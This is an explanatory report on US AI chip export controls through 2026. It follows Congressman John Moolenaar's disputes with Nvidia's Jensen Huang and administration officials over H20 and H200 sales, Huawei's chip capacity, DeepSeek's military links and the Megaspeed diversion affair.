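# John Moolenaar's disputes with Nvidia and export advocates over AI chip policy

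## Who is John Moolenaar, and what is the quarrel over chips about?

John Moolenaar is a Republican congressman from Michigan who has chaired the House Select Committee on China since April 2024. Since 2025 he has argued that the United States should keep its powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence systems, out of China. Nvidia, the California company that sells most of them, and several members of the Trump administration have disagreed. They say the world should build on American technology, and that if the United States refuses to sell it, customers will turn to Chinese competitors.

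The dispute is over export controls, which are US rules that forbid selling a product to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. The US tightened its controls on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, loosened them in steps during 2025 and early 2026, and tightened some of them again in November 2026.

### Who holds which office

Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, set up the Select Committee in January 2023. The Ripon Society's *Chairman Moolenaar Talks Strategy on U.S.-China Competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 discussion in which Moolenaar called the committee one of McCarthy's most important legacies. Moolenaar took over when the first chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, left Congress. Roll Call reported that Moolenaar promised to stop the Chinese Communist Party from stealing American technology and to cut American dependence on it for supplies.

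His committee, the House Select Committee on China, can investigate and recommend policy but cannot act on bills, according to its founding resolution as published by the U.S. Congress. It can hold hearings, and its *Rules of the Select Committee* include one on subpoenas. Mostly, Moolenaar writes letters, which the committee publishes, and releases reports. The committee's April 2026 report covered the legal and illegal ways China acquires advanced AI. In early December 2026, his committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive and its general counsel on successive days, according to the committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). As a member of the House, he can also sponsor bills, but other committees have to take them up.

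The Commerce Department issues licences through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so Moolenaar addresses his complaints about chip sales to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The extent of Commerce's authority became clear in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised its delay in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had all favoured the restriction for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", as Catalini and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*. Since a cabinet secretary backed by three other agencies could not secure the restriction, a committee chairman had little hope of doing so by letter. Critics have also asked whether Lutnick's friendship with Nvidia's chief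 executive weakened his oversight, a charge CBS News set out in *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, co-founded the company in 1993. In one conversation with reporters in December 2025, he said that he supports export controls, in the sense that American companies should get the best chips first, but that he also wants to offer China the most competitive chips he can (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 amid the Megaspeed affair, returned to the job the same month, and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

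President Trump named David Sacks, a technology investor, White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. The government job was part-time, as Weiss (2025) noted in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. The law limited him to 130 days of service, which he did not serve consecutively, according to The Daily Signal. On 26 March 2026, Reuters reported, Sacks said he was leaving that post to become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, of which Huang is also a member. Sacks never had the power to grant a licence. He spoke about the chip decisions of 2025 and January 2026 as a White House official, and anything he said after March 2026 he said as an outside adviser.

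### What the chips do, and how the rules measure them

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the special memory they need is also scarce, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it to secure computing power. A country with few good chips can still train good models, but it will train fewer of them and serve fewer users.

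Developers use the chips to train models and to run them, and the two jobs usually have different hardware limits. During training, the chips run through a huge body of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, billions of times over. They process a lot of data for each parameter they fetch from memory, so the usual limit is how fast they can calculate. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read essentially all of the parameters from memory again, but it does little arithmetic with each one. The limit is therefore often memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor.

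The US rules measure the other quantity, calculating speed, with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The rate is multiplied by 2 because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip handles. If a chip can work in several number formats, the highest result counts. Manufacturers normally advertise the doubled rate, so in practice the result is the advertised speed times the number of bits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the calculation for Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, as 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The same calculation gives 2,368 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit earlier US limits.

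| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 6.0 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H200's computing power and 83% of its memory bandwidth. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The limit for an H200 is about 69. This comparison somewhat overstates the H20's relative performance, because an operator who serves many users at once shares each reading of the parameters among them, which makes computing power matter more. Computing power also matters for processing long prompts. For training, the H200 would be well over six times as fast. Lutnick could therefore cite the H20's computing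 power to call it weak, and Moolenaar could cite its memory bandwidth to call it powerful.

### How the policy changed, 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China on 7 October 2022. The first limit combined computing power with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. On 17 October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high computing power for their area. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then brought out the H20, at about half the new limit. Moolenaar was not leading the committee at the time of either decision, because it did not yet exist in October 2022 and Gallagher was still chairman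 in 2023.

In April 2025, the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which halted its sale. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the TPP limit did not account for. Moolenaar supported it. At the end of the month, Huang was in Washington asking for looser rules on sales to the rest of the world, as King and Hordern (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*. In May, the administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in its last weeks.

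In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20 after all, shortly after Huang met Trump. Lutnick linked the change to a deal over rare earths, minerals whose supply China dominates, and said that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick the same week, objecting that the H20 was far better than anything China could make, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*.

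In August 2025, the White House announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Moolenaar warned that the arrangement would give the government an incentive to license sales that strengthen Chinese AI.

On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for 25% of the sales, according to JD Supra. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading line, and has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Huang had discussed export controls with Trump five days earlier. Two relaxations in six months had now followed meetings between the two men, which shows that Huang had access but not what changed Trump's mind. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again and asked for a briefing by 15 January, as Roy (2025) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip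 Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*.

**January 2026.** On 15 January, the very day of Moolenaar's deadline, the rule that put the decision into effect came into force. Until then officials had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that the answer was no unless the applicant could show an unusual reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review, on these conditions:

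- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports to China will not delay any American customer's order, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.
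- The sale does not breach the existing controls on military users and uses.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips over the internet. The applicant must list remote users who are in, or whose parent company is in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no financial interest in the deal, tests the chips there before export. It may test a sample from each batch.

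Officials will consider an application that meets all of these conditions, but they can still refuse the licence. Without the certification, the presumption of denial applies. It also applies when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China, so the company could find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. Much depends on what the exporter and the buyer certify about themselves, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will routinely check. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, defended the policy in a BIS statement, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

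The U.S. government collects the 25% payment through a separate tariff because the Constitution forbids it to tax exports. Nvidia has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings them into the United States on their way to China, which lets the government charge an import duty.

**After the rule.** China's demand for the chips was unclear at first. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that Beijing was rejecting the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Companies applied anyway. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million or more that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to House figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approved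 chips are not necessarily sold, however. Nvidia describes its actual shipments as limited, and in November it said that it had stopped them.

In November 2026, with the Megaspeed affair in the news, the US government closed a gap in its earlier rules. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting access to them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (roughly the power of 760 H200s) to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The government also began to require licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim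 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Moolenaar also wanted export control legislation, and on 18 November his committee, the House Select Committee on China, was still calling it an urgent need in *ICYMI* (2026). Two days later, Bessent said the proper restrictions were now in place. The administration has kept its January policy on the H200 and has not allowed sales to China of Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin.

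### Three questions in one quarrel

Moolenaar and his opponents often argue as if they had a single disagreement. They have at least three, and different evidence bears on each.

Huang says the export controls have not slowed China down. Moolenaar answers that any chip should be judged by how it compares with what China can make for itself. To determine whether the controls work, one would need to know how many chips Chinese factories produce, how good those chips are, and what Chinese developers would have done with more American ones.

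Nvidia's chips can reach China under a licence or through diversion, which means moving them to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed. Chinese users can also use chips abroad over the internet, which is called remote access. Evidence that chips were obtained or used in any of these ways doesn't by itself prove that China's military has used them. Proof of smuggling also wouldn't settle whether export controls are worth having, because people who think the controls work would want better enforcement, while people who doubt them would say they were bound to fail.

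The executive branch currently decides which AI chips can be exported, and it can change the rules quickly. The January rule took effect within a day of publication, and the law exempted BIS from seeking public comment first. Another rule could reverse it just as fast, or extend the same treatment to Blackwell chips. Moolenaar wants Congress to write limits into statute. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass three measures on chips and chipmaking by the end of the year. A president who wanted to allow sales that a statute forbade would have to go back to Congress, unless the statute allowed him to make exceptions.

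## Do export controls backfire, and how close is China?

Jensen Huang's main objection to the controls is that they help Huawei, the Chinese electronics group whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's. John Moolenaar replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to take advantage. Much of the dispute is therefore about what Chinese factories can produce, which neither man can observe directly.

### Huang's argument

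In May 2025, a month after the government halted H20 sales, Huang laid out most of the argument in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). Developers write software for the computers most people own, which makes those computers more useful, so more people buy them. Nvidia has profited from this loop for years because programmers built their tools on CUDA, its software for running calculations on its chips. Huang says that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that they will build on something else if Nvidia cannot sell there.

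In a July 2025 interview on Chinese state television, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that local companies would serve the Chinese market in Nvidia's absence and that "Huawei will find a way" (transcribed in Geopolitechs, 2025). He had said in May that Chinese technology would then spread around the world. On 3 December 2025, in a conversation at a Washington think tank, published as CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he cited 5G mobile networks as a precedent. Huawei grew large by serving a billion Chinese phone users without competition, then sold its equipment to the countries in China's Belt and Road programme. Huang expects Chinese companies to do the same with AI, and expects countries that build on their technology to find it hard to leave.

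Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in this argument. Huang told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, and that the H20 ban had led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion and lose $15 billion in sales. According to the narrator of the Chinese programme, Huang also said in May that the controls had nearly halved Nvidia's market share in China. By December he was saying Nvidia was not competing there at all.

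Jensen Huang's account of China's position depends on what he is measuring. Late in 2025 he made headlines by saying that China was winning the AI race. At CSIS he said the headline had left out his qualifications, and he compared the two countries at each layer of the industry. He said China had twice as much energy as the United States and built data centres faster. The United States was "generations ahead" on chips and perhaps six months ahead on the best models, but China was well ahead on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk), he said the US had a hundred times more computing power than anywhere else. But he says China already has enough to do the things Washington fears.

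This is hard to reconcile with his sales figures, since customers who had all the computing power they needed would not offer Nvidia $50 billion a year. Patel objected that there is no threshold beyond which more computing power stops helping, because it lets a country train better models and run more copies of them.

Huang also told CSIS that China wouldn't take long to catch up because its semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20–30%. If one industry grew by 100% a year and a rival 20 times its size grew by 25%, the smaller one would catch up in six or seven years. But the AI chip industry is growing much faster than the semiconductor industry as a whole. Patel estimated that Nvidia supplies more than three times as much computing power as it did the previous year, and a competitor that only doubles its output would fall further behind.

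### The H20 and the letter of July 2025

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 18 July 2025 and published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar disputed the idea that Huawei would simply replace Nvidia. He wrote that Nvidia could make H20s on a scale that Chinese companies could not, so a ban was unlikely just to shift demand to them. He cited Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and compared it with the more than 14 million that American companies would deploy. The 14 million figure needs caution because Moolenaar's footnote attributes it to a paper on the AI Diffusion Rule dated July 2024, about six months before the Biden administration issued that rule.

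He also wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could then produce, particularly in memory. The natural comparison is the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, which joins two older processors. Its reported speed and bandwidth come from Wccftech, and total processing performance (TPP) is again the speed multiplied by 16 bits.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
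|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 12,800 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |

Moolenaar was right about memory, where Nvidia's H20 leads Huawei's 910C by 25%, but he was wrong about computing power, because the 910C has more than five times as much. His better argument was that the H20 should be compared with chips China can make itself "at a relevant scale", and it wasn't clear that Huawei's supply of 910Cs met that standard.

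Moolenaar argued that the H20 mattered because it had directly enabled R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Huang more or less agreed in the television interview of 20 July, two days after the letter, saying that DeepSeek had redesigned its model to take advantage of the H20 and had achieved world-class results. He saw this as proof of Chinese ingenuity under constraint, while Moolenaar thought it showed that the constraint was too loose. Moolenaar's other example was Tencent, which had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He thought it had "almost certainly" used a cluster equivalent to about 4,550 H20s or more, large enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules, but he inferred that size and cited no direct measurement.

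Four days after the letter, Moolenaar accepted part of Huang's case in a speech covered in Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). He agreed that H20 sales would help make American technology the global standard and would pay for the next generation of chips, but he thought it mattered more to keep American hardware from strengthening China's military.

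### Huawei's factories and the letter of December 2025

Before President Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, White House officials looked at CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend chips. According to a Bloomberg report that Moolenaar quoted, they found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026.

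Moolenaar replied on 12 December in another letter released by the House Select Committee on China. He wrote that Huawei had matched Nvidia's system by using more than five times as many chips, and that the important measure was aggregate computing power, the combined capacity of all a country's AI chips. By the officials' own comparison, two million 910Cs would provide as much computing power as about 375,000 Blackwells. Moolenaar put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%.

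He also questioned whether the 910C was evidence of Chinese manufacturing. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see who made them, had found key components in it from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. If each 910C uses two, that would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, which Huawei could ship even if China lacked the factories to replace the TSMC chips.

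Other parts of the letter are weaker. Moolenaar said Huawei's planned 910D was a step backward, a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not match the 910C. His only source was an article on AInvest, an investment website.

In the Patel interview, Huang responded to the shortfall by saying that China can use more chips because it has so much energy. When Patel put the 910C at a third to a half of an H200, Huang said that the Chinese would use twice as many. The 910C's reported specifications are higher than Patel's estimate, at 81% of the H200's computing power and 67% of its bandwidth. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Moolenaar quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that China is short of silicon rather than power.

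### What a batch of H200s would add

Suppose that Huawei makes 200,000 chips in a year, Kessler's estimate for 2025, and that all of them are 910Cs:

200,000 × 12,800 = 2.56 billion TPP

Now add 20,000 H200s, about the number that reportedly reached two Chinese companies in the summer of 2026:

20,000 × 15,832 = 0.32 billion TPP

The year's total rises by 12%, to 2.88 billion. The result depends heavily on the number of H200s and the guess about Huawei's output. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, for instance, assumed Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, a deliberately high figure.

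| H200s added | Increase if Huawei makes 200,000 chips | Increase if Huawei makes 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12% | 1% |
| 200,000 | 124% | 12% |
| 879,868 | 544% | 54% |

The last row is the number of H200-class chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved by May 2026 for companies with Chinese ties, treated here as if all were H200s bound for China. A licence matters more when Huawei is weaker. Officials who thought that Huawei was about to make millions of chips had some reason to worry less about H200 sales, but even if they were right, the approved chips would have been equivalent to half of Huawei's annual output.

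McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce 5% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it made 800,000 chips in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

Most of the evidence that emerged in 2026 was about market share. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported in October. Chinese companies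 did turn to Huawei, as Huang had predicted. But a company can lead a market without making many chips if its main rival has left. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips but gave no source.

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. It also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). This is awkward for Huang, because if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to China adds to Chinese computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Huang can still argue that a protected market pays for Huawei's future factories, though that would take years to test. His prediction about exports is also largely untested. Huawei wants to compete worldwide, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer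 to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says the 960 will go on sale in 2027, but a company short of chips at home has few to spare for customers abroad.

### Why the model gap looks smaller

Huang mostly cites AI models as evidence that the controls have failed, while Moolenaar cites total computing capacity as evidence that they work. The White House compared individual systems. All three could be right, because China could be months behind on models, level on a particular system and far behind in total computing capacity.

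Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could help explain the difference. In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said it had probably used Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. Huang credits Chinese researchers for the country's progress, and told Patel that people with limited computing power "come up with extremely smart algorithms".

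If the accusation is right, the six-month gap that Huang described in 2025 may be a poor measure of how far behind Chinese developers would be without American models to learn from. Chip controls alone would also not be enough to protect the American lead, because imitating a model takes far less computing power than developing an original one. And if Moonshot did use Nvidia chips, a leading Chinese developer was still using American hardware years after the controls began, even though Huang says the controls are driving developers away from it.

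### What China did when it could buy

Nvidia did not regain its place in the Chinese market after Washington allowed it to sell the H20. Five months after the company announced that licences were coming, Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia might be the first company in history to be banned by both the United States and China.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, Moolenaar noted in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China. He objected that Nvidia would have to build the rest with scarce memory that Blackwell chips also use, at the expense of American buyers. Beijing was less keen, and in July it was considering letting the companies buy 200,000, less than half of what they had asked for, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Kessler told Congress that month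 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. The US had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside mainland China so that domestic chipmakers could grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). This conflicted with the US rule of January 2026, which presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China. Regulators told the companies they could use Hong Kong, which has its own customs system but is treated as part of China under US export rules.

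Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in licensed third-quarter sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. If those two batches were all it sold, each chip would have cost $120,000, so it very probably sold other batches too. In November the company said it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

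Huang can fairly say that Beijing is using Nvidia's absence to build up its own industry. His remedy was for Washington to let Nvidia compete, but when it did, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Lifting the controls earlier, before Chinese alternatives had improved, might have worked better. Chinese companies' orders for H200s fit Moolenaar's case, since companies with an adequate domestic supply would not have asked for so many. But so few arrived that there is little evidence from 2026 to test his warning about the effects of large sales.

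### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

Moolenaar's own proposal would have allowed some sales. In his July letter he suggested a limit slightly above what China can make, and on 25 August 2025 he sent Lutnick a fuller version, which the House Select Committee on China published as a "rolling technical threshold". It has two main parts:

- **A limit on each chip.** American companies could sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the best it can produce at commercial scale. BIS would set the limit using TPP, performance density (computing power for a chip's area), the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. It would rely on an annual intelligence assessment of China's chip industry.
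- **A limit on the total.** China's aggregate computing power, counting both its own chips and American ones, would stay at or below 10% of that of the United States.

The same technical limit would apply to Chinese customers who rent chips from American cloud companies, and American buyers would have priority. Moolenaar hoped to keep China dependent on US hardware while holding back its most advanced AI.

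Much would depend on the intelligence assessment. If officials took the 910C as the benchmark, the H20 would be well under the limit on computing power but 25% over on bandwidth, and they would have to decide whether 25% is marginal. The H200 would exceed the 910C by 24% on computing power and 50% on bandwidth. If officials decided the 910C was really a Taiwanese and Korean product, as Moolenaar argued in December, the benchmark would fall and the H20 might clearly exceed it.

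The limit on China's total computing power could also defeat the other half of the plan. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power, China's allowance is 7.5%. Once China reached that with its own or smuggled chips, BIS would have to refuse every sale, and the dependence Moolenaar wanted to preserve would fade. He also assumed China would keep buying chips only slightly better than its own, which looks doubtful now that Beijing has restricted H200 purchases.

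The January 2026 rule instead sets a fixed TPP ceiling, about 64% above the 910C's, and limits each product's shipments without capping China's total.

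## Do Nvidia's chips reach China's military or get smuggled there?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chip technology, reasoning that no army would rely on a supply its rival could cut off. That year he also said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) contrasts this statement with his later sworn testimony.

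His reasoning about the military doesn't account for the possibility that an army might well avoid building its own systems on American chips and still use AI that a Chinese company had trained on them. Most of Moolenaar's evidence about the military concerns this indirect use.

### Nvidia, DeepSeek and the letter of January 2026

On 28 January 2026, two weeks after the H200 rule took effect, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about DeepSeek. His committee had asked Nvidia for documents about its relationship with the company. According to the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the documents show that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia noted in an internal report that training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, had taken only 2.788 million hours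 of chip time, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-install product for its business customers and used R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on Nvidia chips.

The quotations about training prove less than the letter suggests. Both the chip-hours figure and the phrase about co-design appeared in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, which used the phrase to describe DeepSeek's own work. Nvidia's staff may have been repeating the report. They could still have helped a lot, as Moolenaar says they did, but the letter includes no estimate of how much chip time their help saved.

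Moolenaar relied on published research to link DeepSeek to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had found procurement records in October 2025 showing that the PLA was adding DeepSeek's models to its systems. Military hospitals and mobilisation planning units had reportedly begun using the models, and the PLA was testing them for command and intelligence work. Chinese police were reportedly adding them to surveillance systems.

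The House Select Committee on China headlined its press release "Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army". The letter doesn't establish that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) used Nvidia products. It cites military use of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download for free, but no case of a PLA unit running Nvidia hardware.

Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's explanation that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and to improve its own products. Huang gives this flywheel, a loop of developers and customers, as his reason for selling to China.

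Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian research lab when Nvidia helped it. DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, and nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that their chips will not serve military users. Moolenaar argued that such a certificate is worth little if Nvidia could not tell what DeepSeek would become.

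This is a reasonable argument against relying on certificates, but it gives little reason to think Nvidia did anything wrong. Nor does it show that DeepSeek was a military company in disguise, as Moolenaar's phrase about its "true nature" implies. An army can download a free model without dealing with its developer. If military use were enough to prove assistance, a company that helped train a freely downloadable American model would be assisting the PLA if Chinese officers later used it.

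He asked Lutnick for two things, and for a briefing by 13 February:

- Commerce should issue guidance on the H200 rule that would keep military users from getting the kind of access that the PLA got from DeepSeek.
- The Commerce office that handles foreign technology risks should propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. Moolenaar cited tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt touched on subjects such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not determine why.

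The first request would be hard to meet without banning the sales. Commerce can control who has a chip, but once a Chinese company has used it to train a model and put the model online, a licence condition can't keep the PLA from downloading the model. Moolenaar seems to have known this. He wrote that chip sales to apparently civilian Chinese buyers would "inevitably" break the military restrictions, and that Commerce should enforce those restrictions even if no H200 could then go to China. Five months earlier he had proposed letting American companies sell China chips slightly better than China's own. He could hold both positions if he thought such chips would add little to what the PLA could get anyway, but he didn't make that exception in the January letter.

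### How chips reach buyers who should not have them

Nvidia's chips usually change hands several times before anyone uses them. A manufacturer such as Super Micro builds them into servers, and a cloud company buys the servers, sometimes through a distributor, and installs them in a data centre. Each seller has to trust its own customer about what happens to the chips next. Huang told the House in December that there were "too many points of leakages" along the way, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

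A smuggler can set up or hire a company in a country that faces looser US rules, order servers for a data centre there, and send some of them on to China. Chinese developers can also use chips in other countries remotely, without any shipment to China. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that they were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

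An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may catch smuggling, at least if nobody moves them afterwards, but can't tell from the count who is logging in.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the affair. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Megaspeed's megafast money*, cite Singapore government records that list its assets as $75 in 2022 and nearly $3 billion in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

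Estimates of the sums involved vary widely. On 15 November 2026, in a television interview that the House Select Committee on China excerpted, Moolenaar said Megaspeed had obtained "over $12 billion of high-end chips". Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. If both the $12 billion and the $3 billion figures are right, Megaspeed must have bought most of its chips in a fairly short period, passed many of them on, or had access to chips it did not own.

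Other figures cover more than Megaspeed. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) reports that Yang, of the technology publication The Information, described a $7.5 billion "chip gap" that points to other intermediaries. *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron, 2026) recounts a May 2026 allegation by Culper Research, a firm that bets on share prices falling, that a smuggling network might account for over $43 billion, or more than a fifth, of Nvidia's revenue for the 2026 financial year. The claim is unproven, and Culper stood to gain if investors believed it.

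Moolenaar's figure covers all the chips Megaspeed obtained, whether or not they reached China. It is five times the $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips to China that Nvidia reported for the third quarter of 2026. If a fifth of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the value smuggled through that one company would be about equal to Nvidia's licensed sales for that quarter.

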